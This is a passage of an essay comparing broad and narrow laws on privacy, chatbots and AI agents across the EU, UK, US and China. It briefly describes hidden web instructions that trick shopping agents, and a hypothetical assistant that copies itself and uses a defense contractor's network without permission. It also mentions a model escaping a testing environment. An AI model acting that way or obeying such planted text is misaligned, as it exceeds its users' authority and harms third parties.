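Enforcement also seems to matter when countries have similar rules on paper. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited websites from ten countries and measured the sites' connections to trackers, the software that follows people's activity online. The same 525 popular websites made 50.5 percent fewer of these connections when visited from Germany or Spain than from the other eight countries. Five of those eight also require consent before tracking, but Yu and colleagues classify enforcement as low in four of them and medium in the fifth. By March 2026, EU regulators had issued 833 fines, worth about €3 billion, to companies that lacked an adequate legal ground for using data. Wealth and advertising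 markets also differ between these countries, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of enforcement.

A law's breadth therefore seems to determine which new technologies it can cover, while enforcement determines whether companies change what they do. The Illinois law happened to name a kind of data that became much more important after 2008. HIPAA's drafters were less lucky, and letting patients sue under it would not have helped users of apps it doesn't cover.

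### Whether tracking fell

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied more than 27,000 websites during 2018 while appearing to browse from France. They counted the outside technology companies, such as advertising networks, that each site connected to. A week after the GDPR took effect, these connections had fallen by 15 percent. By the end of the year they had returned to their earlier level, although those to advertising companies were still 6 percent lower.

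The rebound doesn't prove that the law had stopped working. Websites had been adding vendors for over a decade, so the total might have been higher without the GDPR. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group of unaffected sites. Websites also had little reason to fear penalties at first, because regulators didn't issue major fines for illegal cookies until December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million.

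Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, did have a comparison group. They followed 294 online publishers from May 2017 to December 2019. The average number of trackers rose from 16.61 to 22.77 on publishers subject to the GDPR, and from 9.26 to 19.37 on the others. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases:

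(22.77 − 16.61) − (19.37 − 9.26) ≈ −3.95 trackers per publisher.

The number of trackers per publisher grew after the GDPR, but it was about 15 percent lower than Miller and colleagues would have expected without the law. The GDPR had a clear effect on trackers that collect and share personal data, but little effect on advertising trackers. The estimate is uncertain because the comparison group started with far fewer trackers and may have been catching up. When the researchers used a less complete set of almost 30,000 publishers, the effect shrank to about one tracker per publisher.

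Newer measurements show that visitors in France are tracked much less than visitors in Ohio, but the gap narrows when they click "accept" on consent banners. *RegTrack* (Prasad, Vora and colleagues, 2026) measured tracking on 743 popular websites from eight locations. On sites with a consent banner, visitors who clicked nothing connected to an average of 9.3 tracking domains in France and 48.5 in Ohio. After they clicked "accept", the averages rose to 33.9 and 56.2.

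Prasad and colleagues cite research in which 72 percent of people accepted everything. If that held in both places, the average French visitor would meet

0.72 × 33.9 + 0.28 × 9.3 ≈ 27 tracking domains,

while the average Ohio visitor would meet about 54. By this rough calculation, tracking in France is half as heavy, though fewer sites show banners in Ohio, so the two averages don't cover exactly the same sites. Some websites also ignore the choice. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on web tracking, cites many studies in which sites failed to respect or correctly record users' consent.

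When some people refuse consent to tracking, others can become easier to track. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, used records from a company that places advertisements on travel websites around the world. Under the GDPR, the number of cookies the company saw fell by about 12.5 percent relative to countries outside the law, but the remaining users were 8 percent more trackable, meaning the company was more likely to see them again.

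Suppose, for example, that 80 people keep their cookies and 10 people delete theirs between two visits. The company sees 100 apparent visitors, because each of the 10 looks like two people, and it recognizes 80 of them when they return. If those 10 refuse cookies altogether, the company sees 80 visitors and recognizes all of them. It has 20 percent less data, but the data is more accurate, and it never had a useful profile of the people who left.

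### What the GDPR cost small and large companies

The week after the GDPR took effect, concentration among website vendors rose by 17 percent, Johnson and colleagues found. Google and Facebook gained the most. A common measure of concentration squares each company's market share and adds the results. Suppose websites have 100 connections to vendors, 40 to one large vendor and 10 to each of six small ones. The measure is

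0.40² + 6 × 0.10² = 0.22.

If websites then drop 15 connections, all to small vendors, the large vendor's share rises from 40 to 47 percent and the measure rises to 0.27. The large vendor has won no new business, but its rivals are weaker. A website might keep the large vendor because it offers a better product or seems legally safer.

The overall increase in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, though the advertising category was still 6.3 percent more concentrated than before. Miller and colleagues found that, over a longer period, the GDPR reduced trackers from large providers by about 2.4 per publisher. This result makes it less certain that the GDPR gave large providers a lasting benefit, though they could still have gained market share if small providers lost proportionally more.

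The GDPR seems to have done more harm in the app market. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR caused more than a third of available apps to leave and reduced the entry of new ones by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*. Developers can't easily predict which apps people will like, so discouraging new apps prevents some good ones. Apps that were already popular faced fewer new competitors.

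These estimates are less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. The GDPR applied to any app with European users, so Janßen and colleagues struggled to find unaffected apps for comparison. Fewer new apps appeared on Apple's store too, which makes a change in Google's policies a less likely explanation, but something else could have affected both stores. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the law. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, so it probably understates the effect. Apps did ask for less sensitive data after 2018, but this partly continued an earlier trend.

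The advertising company that Aridor and colleagues studied fared better. It lost clicks when people refused consent, but advertisers gradually bid more for the users who remained, and the overall fall in revenue was too small to distinguish from chance. A data company that survives the change can apparently recover some of its losses, though it may not if too few users consent.

The 2026 review *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports two broader estimates. Frey and Presidente found that the GDPR cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1 percent, with a heavier burden on smaller firms. Demirer and colleagues found that EU firms stored 26 percent less data than comparable American firms and processed 15 percent less. Reducing data use was one of the law's aims, so the second result is partly a success. None of these studies estimates the value of the privacy people gained,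 so they can't show whether the law was worth its cost.

### The GDPR and ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. On March 20, 2023, a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal ground for collecting so much personal data to train its models, that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that OpenAI didn't check users' ages.

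OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding a way to object to the use of personal data in training, clearer privacy information and an age check. Italy had got a new kind of product changed within five months of its release without passing a new law. The Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, had already acted against the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023, partly because of risks to children. New York's companion chatbot law took effect more than two and a half years later.

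The final penalty came much later, in December 2024, when the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal ground and for failing to be open with users, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reported. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on March 18, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), an announcement by a law firm that lists OpenAI as a client, notes that the ruling also canceled an order that OpenAI run a public information campaign about AI training.

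PPC Land reports that the court found Italy had no authority to judge OpenAI. The finding did not clear the company of breaking the GDPR. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when Italy's regulator, the Garante, began its investigation, but it had one in Ireland by the time the Garante issued the fine. The rule spares companies from facing 27 investigations, but here it helped undo more than a year of work by the regulator that had acted first.

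### Amending the GDPR for AI training

Whether companies may train AI on personal data remains partly open. A developer that copies billions of web pages can't ask everyone mentioned on them for consent, so developers usually rely on the legal ground of legitimate interest. In December 2024 the EU's data protection regulators said jointly that this ground could be valid for AI models, depending on the circumstances of each case.

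In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle the matter in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an effort to cut companies' compliance costs. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its position on October 21, 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the Council's text would expressly let companies develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Many companies already do this, but the new article would give them firmer legal support.

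White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council would keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb nevertheless called the amendment a "digital expropriation" of Europeans and said it would create massive loopholes. The amendment isn't law. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, but in October its political camps were still far apart, according to Ströbele Romero in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

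The GDPR's broad wording covered ChatGPT from its release but left unclear whether OpenAI had trained it legally. Four years later, the EU is trying to replace part of that general standard with a provision specific to AI. If the amendment passes, regulators could still object to how a particular company uses people's data, but they would find it harder to argue, as the Garante did, that a developer had no legal ground for training on it.

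## How each approach meets a new capability

The GDPR covered ChatGPT from its first day, and Italy's regulator got the product changed within five months. But a court later annulled the regulator's fine, and the EU may loosen the rule behind it. Since a law can adapt well in one way and badly in another, it helps to use four measures:

- Coverage on arrival: whether the existing text applies to a new product or behavior as soon as it appears.
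- Time to a remedy: how many months pass before someone has to change a product, pay compensation or obey a new duty.
- Fit: whether the remedy reduces the danger that the new capability creates.
- Political survival: whether legislators pass the law, and whether it then escapes repeal, postponement and preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law).

A bad result on one measure can cancel good results on the others. Suppose a new capability causes harm at a steady rate for T months. Let m be the number of months before a remedy takes effect, f the share of the harm that the remedy then prevents, and s the chance that the law survives. The expected share of harm prevented is

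s × f × (T − m) / T.

Covering a new capability when it arrives matters because it lowers m. Suppose a general law already applies, but courts need 24 months to enforce it. After that it prevents half the harm, and it has a 40 percent chance of surviving. Over five years, it would prevent 12 percent of the harm on average. A narrow law that takes 30 months to pass, then prevents 60 percent of the harm and has a 90 percent chance of surviving, would prevent 27 percent. The general law would also prevent 27 percent if it were equally likely to survive, so the narrow law's whole advantage in this example comes from its better chance of surviving politically.

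### How the instruments score

| Instrument | Coverage on arrival | Time to a remedy | Fit | Political survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Strong for physical injury | 23 months from Sewell Setzer's death to a settlement; about 14 years for Kaley | Partial: misses small, diffuse and catastrophic losses | Strong for existing law; the AI LEAD Act hasn't passed |
| Licensing | Depends on the trigger; DeepSeek-R1 fell below the EU's threshold | Untested | Potentially strong for catastrophes, but current tests are weak | Weak so far |
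| Business-model rules | Weak: advertising and feed rules mostly miss chatbots | Over two years from the passage of New York's feed law to its start date | Partial: suits harms that grow with time spent | Mixed: constant court challenges |
| Sexual deepfake laws | Partial: many Grok images fell outside the US law | 11 months for the EU ban | Strong for explicit images, weak for bikini edits | Strong, though Minnesota's ban is on hold |
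| Chatbot laws | Partial: depends on each definition | 35 months from ChatGPT's release to New York's law | Unmeasured | Strong: 12 states |
| Bias laws | Partial: informal use of a chatbot may escape | No ruling on bias after three years of *Mobley* | Weak: few audits, little data on age | Weak for Colorado's first Act, stronger for older discrimination law |
| General privacy law | Strong | Five months in Italy | Partial: deals with data more than with what a chatbot tells a child | Mixed: in force since 2018, but amendments are pending |

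These ratings are rough judgments, and the times are measured from different events, so they don't form a ranking. Negligence law and the GDPR do best on coverage, but both predate the current dispute over AI, so neither had to get through a legislature while AI companies lobbied against it. A new law with equally broad wording would face much more opposition.

### Britain's broad duty and its missing chatbots

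Britain's Online Safety Act was deliberately written to last. The government chose a duty of care over a list of dos and don'ts. Companies must assess the risks on their services and take proportionate steps to reduce them, and the regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes of practice that explain how. Jeremy Wright, the minister in charge when the government produced its first proposals, defended this choice in evidence to a House of Lords committee in November 2026. He said that a list of dos and don'ts goes out of date "almost as soon as you have finished writing it", according to the uncorrected transcript, the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026).

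The Act is broad about harms but much narrower about who must prevent them. It covers services where users share material with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it meets all of these conditions:

- People can interact only with the chatbot, and not with other users.
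- It doesn't search multiple websites or databases when it answers.
- It can't generate pornographic content.

Suppose two chatbots give a suicidal teenager the same dangerous advice, but one searches the web and the other relies only on what it learned in training. The Act covers the chatbot that searches the web but may not cover the other, even though the danger to the teenager is the same.

Unforeseen technology doesn't fully explain this gap. The Act became law on October 26, 2023 (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*, House of Commons Library briefing), almost 11 months after ChatGPT was released. The drafters had built the Act's categories around social media and search, and a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit easily into either.

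Ofcom took a while to clarify the boundary. In November 2024, it told companies in an open letter that generative AI tools might fall within the Act (Inside Global Tech, *Ofcom explains how the UK Online Safety Act will apply*, 2025). In April 2025, Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, complained that Ofcom had repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the Act's duties on illegal content (The Star, *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns*, 2025). The news service MLex reported that Ofcom admitted ChatGPT was in a gray area. Ofcom explained the exemptions in December 2025.

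Within weeks, Grok was producing sexualized images of real people. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, where Grok's account had posted the images, but it couldn't investigate the stand-alone Grok service in the same way. The law firm RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* quotes Ofcom's statement that images a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally outside the Act. According to the law firm Wiggin, Ofcom did open an investigation into the companion chatbot company Novi over its age checks. But that case relied on the Act's rules about pornography, which wouldn't help a child whose chatbot encouraged self-harm.

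The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government the power to close the gap. On December 8, 2026, the government opened a consultation on how to use that power, and it plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation closes on January 26, 2027, almost 50 months after ChatGPT's release. Eight in ten British children now use AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, and both groups use them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

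The next extension could be quicker, because ministers can now act through regulations instead of a new Act of Parliament. The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf, but it concerns illegal content. The new duties would therefore apply to a chatbot that encourages suicide, but might not apply to one that makes a lonely teenager emotionally dependent on it, because that may not be illegal.

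For services already within the Act, Ofcom can respond to new dangers by changing its codes. On November 16, 2026, the government put changes to four codes, and one new code, before Parliament. They recommend that certain services use technology to find previously unidentified child sexual abuse images (Murray, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026). Ofcom had begun this round of changes on June 30, 2025 (Ofcom, *Online Safety*, 2025), so even an update that needed no new Act took more than 16 months to reach Parliament.

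Ofcom has also applied the duty more narrowly than it is written. Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped develop the duty of care, told the Lords committee that Ofcom's codes concentrate on things the Act specifically mentions, such as takedown systems and age checks. Woods had expected the regulator to go further without explicit instructions. If regulators generally behave this way, a broad duty may still need a list of examples, which someone will have to update.

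The Communications and Digital Committee also heard that children's exposure to harmful content hadn't changed significantly nine months after the Act's child-safety duties began. Wright, who admitted feeling parental responsibility for the Act, suggested that harms were multiplying, so unchanged exposure might not mean the Act had failed. That is possible, but we can't tell without a comparison group. Woods pointed out that enforcement was only beginning.

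### AI agents that shop and send email

AI agents such as OpenAI's Dots can buy things, send email and browse the web through their users' accounts. Suppose an American asks an agent to book a hotel, and it spends $1,400 on a nonrefundable stay for the wrong dates.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, predates this technology but still covers it. Under the act, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did, so the hotel can probably keep the money. Because the act was written to make automated deals enforceable, it does little for the user.

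Payment law may not help either. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits what consumers lose when someone makes an unauthorized payment from their bank account. But a payment generally isn't unauthorized if the consumer gave the payer access to the account, and this user deliberately gave the agent access. It is less clear whether the limit applies if hidden instructions on a web page trick the agent into paying a thief.

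European consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. They could return a mattress that an AI agent bought by mistake, but the right doesn't cover hotel bookings for specific dates.

Consumer law also prohibits deception. Dickinson (2026) notes in *Law Proofing the Future* that the FTC asks whether a claim is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances". A hotel website could show people the correct price and give AI agents a false one in text that only software reads. The user would lose money without seeing the false claim. A court would probably treat deceiving the agent as deceiving its user, but the FTC adopted that wording in 1983, with human readers in mind.

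The user could sue the agent's developer, but negligence law usually doesn't compensate people for purely financial losses, and few lawyers would take a case worth $1,400. If the same fault cost 50,000 users $100 each, the developer would have caused $5 million in losses and might pay almost none of it, especially if its terms of service ruled out class actions. The AI LEAD Act would help with the negligence problem, because it counts financial loss as harm.

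Strangers may have an even harder time, since they may not know whose agent hurt them. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company accepts responsibility for the agent that approved the connection.

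Arbel and colleagues argue that the law must be able to trace each action to an accountable human. They also want the law to distinguish one AI system from another, so that a penalty affects the system that misbehaved. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and each of its actions would need a secure digital certificate. An AI system that needed the corporation's money and computing power to pursue its goals would have a reason to avoid damages.

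That last step is a prediction about how future AI systems will respond to incentives. Even if it proved wrong, a victim could use the certificates to find the owner. But Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough companies to adopt the arrangement voluntarily, so they discuss legal mandates. Even liability, the most general instrument available, might need new legislation before it works well for agents.

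The EU's AI Act also covers agents, since its definition of an AI system includes software that operates with some autonomy. Its strictest duties apply to listed high-risk uses, which don't include booking hotels. If the agent exchanged messages with a hotel clerk, the clerk should be told that it was an AI system. The developer would also have to assess serious risks if the underlying model were powerful enough, but none of these duties would get a European user's money back.

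Agents also raise the question of whether a website must let them in. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking, by using customers' Amazon accounts without Amazon's permission. The customers had given the agent permission to use their accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge sided with Amazon at an early stage of the case, and Perplexity appealed.

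Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a narrow bill, would answer that question directly. It would require large online platforms to let users delegate certain tasks to agents. The agents' providers would have to protect users' privacy and might have to register with the FTC. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) mentions technical standards and a complaints process in its summary of the bill, but no compensation for a mistaken purchase.

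### China's sequence of narrow rules

China's internet regulator has mostly dealt with one kind of AI product at a time. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, required companies whose services could influence public opinion to register their algorithms and undergo security assessments. The rules also gave users the right to switch off personalized recommendations.

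A narrow law can cover a new product on arrival if its definition happens to include that product. Chinese regulators adopted rules on synthetic media on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules reused the register and the security assessments, and required labels on generated material that might mislead people. Their definition included generated text and dialogue as well as fake videos, so China had a binding rule for chatbots when the rules took effect on January 10, 2023, less than six weeks after ChatGPT's release.

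The regulator still decided that generative AI needed its own rules. It published a draft in April 2023, and the final version took effect on August 15. The draft would have required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data, which hardly any developer could have done. The final rules required them to take effective measures to improve accuracy. Services that could influence public opinion had to go through the same registration and security assessments as before.

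In September 2025, labelling rules specified how companies must mark generated content, both visibly and in a file's hidden data. In December, draft rules on human-like chatbots followed. These would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. The draft again relied on security assessments and the algorithm register.

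Reusing these tools makes each new rule cheaper to write. If an existing register cut the extra drafting cost in Kaplow's comparison from $1 million to $300,000, a rule that saved $10,000 per application would break even after 30 applications instead of 100. That makes narrow rules more practical for products that change quickly.

The method has its own drawbacks. A company that offers a companion chatbot may have to comply with several overlapping sets of rules. The generative AI rules also exempt systems that companies don't offer to the public, so they wouldn't cover an incident like the escape of OpenAI's model from a closed testing environment.

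China's speed also depends on its political system. Regulators there don't face the free-speech lawsuits that have delayed American laws. One purpose of the rules is censorship, and the generative AI rules require services to uphold "core socialist values". An American state could copy the register and the standard forms, but its laws could still be challenged in court.

Chatbots still allow a rough comparison between countries, because ChatGPT's release gives them a common starting date. Italy used a general privacy law to get changes to ChatGPT in five months, and China's rules on generative AI took effect after eight and a half months. New York's companion chatbot law took 35 months, and Britain will need about 50 or more to extend its broad duty to more chatbots. Broad laws produced both the fastest result and the slowest. Italy's law already covered ChatGPT and its regulator was willing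 to use it, while Britain's law left out many chatbots.

### Dickinson's case for general law

Dickinson argues that legislatures should usually leave new technologies to general law, such as contract, property, fraud and negligence law. He thinks laws about a particular technology "ossify", staying fixed while the technology and its uses change. In his view, legislators can't know enough about a new product to regulate it well, and large companies help write the rules. Laws are also hard to repeal, and agencies need years to update their regulations.

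Elevators are one of his examples. Courts in the early twentieth century already expected owners to build and maintain them with reasonable care. Legislatures nevertheless wrote detailed rules about brakes, ropes and operators. In 1901 Minnesota required elevator operators to have licenses, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. The duty of reasonable care still makes sense, but licensing elevator operators now seems quaint.

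Dickinson sees the same resilience in the law's response to chatbots. ChatGPT once generated a false statement that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation law can deal with such a statement because liability depends on whether someone published a damaging falsehood with the required degree of fault, not on whether a person composed it. A Georgia court had already upheld a phone company's liability for a printing error that changed a repair shop's slogan from "Get it in gear" to "Get it in rear".

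Dickinson accepts that some AI accidents will be difficult for courts. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that doesn't exist, nobody may be able to find the fault in its software. But he argues that courts can already infer carelessness from the accident itself, impose strict liability, or compare the car's record with those of human drivers and other systems, though he doesn't choose between these options.

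He objects to narrow laws more than to legislation itself. He counts the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices, which Congress created by statute, as a good general law. The GDPR's treatment of ChatGPT and the contrast between HIPAA and the FTC's case against Flo Health both support his argument about coverage. Google's attempts to get exemptions from state chatbot bills fit his warning about companies writing the rules.

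But Dickinson doesn't show that general law made elevators safe. He mocks the odd details of elevator legislation but doesn't compare accidents before and after the rules on brakes and ropes. Those rules might have saved lives even if some of the others were silly.

### The slowness and uncertainty of courts

General law can also leave people waiting years to learn what it means. Dickinson himself describes legal adaptation as "often slow, sometimes in spurts, but effective".

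The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act illustrates the problem, although Dickinson uses it as evidence against technology-specific laws. Congress wrote it in 1986 with hackers and government computers in mind, then extended it in 1996 to almost any computer connected to the internet. The Act prohibits exceeding "authorized access". As computers became ordinary office equipment, employers and prosecutors argued that breaking a workplace policy counted as exceeding authorized access, which meant that an employee who checked personal email at work might have committed a federal crime.

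Federal appeals courts disagreed about the phrase for decades. The Supreme Court settled much of the dispute in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, 35 years after Congress passed the law. A police officer had permission to use a license plate database for work but searched it for personal reasons. The court ruled 6–3 that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to obtain the information.

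The law named a technology, as Dickinson says, but much of the trouble came from a vague phrase that courts had to interpret. Amazon's case against Perplexity has already raised a new question about whether a customer's permission is enough for the customer's software agent under that phrase. Courts would have to interpret a broad standard for AI in the same way.

Courts can be much quicker in simple cases. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong information about bereavement fares. Fifteen months later, in February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. The tribunal applied the ordinary law on careless misstatements and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. However, the tribunal handles small claims, and its decision doesn't bind other courts.

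Companies can keep courts from setting a precedent in larger cases by settling, as Character.AI and Google did with Megan Garcia and social media companies did after Kaley's verdict. Families received money sooner, but other companies and families learned less about what reasonable care requires. A regulator can avoid this problem by publishing a rule, even if the rule needs changing two years later.

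Dickinson's argument against requiring permission in advance is also weakest for the most serious dangers. He wants the law to respond after a technology causes harm, which makes sense for a wrong air fare. But if an AI system might help kill thousands of people, even a fast and fair court would act too late.

However, some of the delay in the United States supports Dickinson's argument. Section 230 is specific to the internet, and courts might have adapted negligence law to social media sooner without it.

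### Which laws survive politics

EU legislators have treated broad and narrow rules differently within a single law, the AI Act. The Act's broad duties for high-risk systems cover fields from hiring and education to migration. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, Cuatrecasas reports. It set August 2, 2028, as the date for AI built into products such as medical devices. The regulation that postponed these duties also added the narrower ban on nudification systems.

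The European Commission had proposed a more flexible delay, with the duties beginning only after it confirmed that technical standards and other compliance tools were ready. The Council and the Parliament preferred fixed dates, which give companies more certainty. But the duties could then begin before the standards are finished, which might lead to pressure for another delay.

Postponement also reduces the number of systems the rules will cover. If a company lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the start date, it can generally keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Companies now have 16 more months to introduce stand-alone systems under this exemption. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could stay exempt for years, though frequent updates would make that harder.

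The high-risk rules remain law, so the EU may still enforce them. But Colorado also postponed its broad law before repealing it, which suggests that a delay can be an early sign of repeal.

In the United States, federal law could also override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and told officials to prepare a federal proposal that would override many of them, but not those on child safety. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

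Members of Congress have since moved towards narrower preemption in at least one bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act they introduced in July would have blocked only new state requirements for transparency about catastrophic risk, and Trahan's later revision would not override stronger state laws. But the Senate draft that Stan described in September still combined new federal requirements with broader preemption.

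In June the White House offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age checks and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses, if Congress would block state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Such a deal would replace broader state laws with narrow federal protections.

Federal action could undo even narrow state laws. The 2026 version of the NO FAKES Act would override state laws on digital replicas, except for rights to sue that existed on January 2, 2025. The Justice Department has supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the varied state laws to persist after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, though the new Congress could create a federal standard.

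### The selection problem

Narrow laws pass more often than broad ones, which makes the records of the two hard to compare. As of August 3, 2026, Steptoe's selective list of federal AI bills contained one enacted law, the Take It Down Act. The House had passed the KIDS Act, which would require a chatbot to tell minors that it is not human. The Senate had passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. The AI LEAD Act and the FRONTIER Act had only been introduced.

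Suppose legislators introduce 100 narrow bills and 100 broad ones, and pass 20 of the narrow bills and two of the broad ones. If half the laws of each kind fail when a new capability arrives, ten narrow laws and one broad law will fail. The failure rate is the same for both kinds, but critics who see ten failures against one could easily conclude that narrow laws adapt badly. Even if both broad laws succeeded, that would be weak evidence that broad laws adapt better, because with a failure rate of one half it would happen by chance one time in four.

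Audits and court cases can reveal a law's flaws only after it passes. The Take It Down Act's gaps became obvious because people could compare its text with a real case, Grok's images. Nobody can examine how a federal licensing authority would have handled the same images, because the bill to create one never passed.

Legislators tend to pass narrow laws when a harm is visible and widely condemned, so these laws may be easier to enforce than a law on a disputed harm such as algorithmic bias. This could make narrow laws look better than they are. The general laws that survive are not a random sample either. Negligence has lasted for centuries partly because courts kept changing it, and people rarely cite the general doctrines that courts abandoned.

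A fairer test would follow all serious proposals, including those that failed, from their introduction and apply each text to the same new products. That would show which proposals would have covered a product, but not whether anyone would have enforced them.
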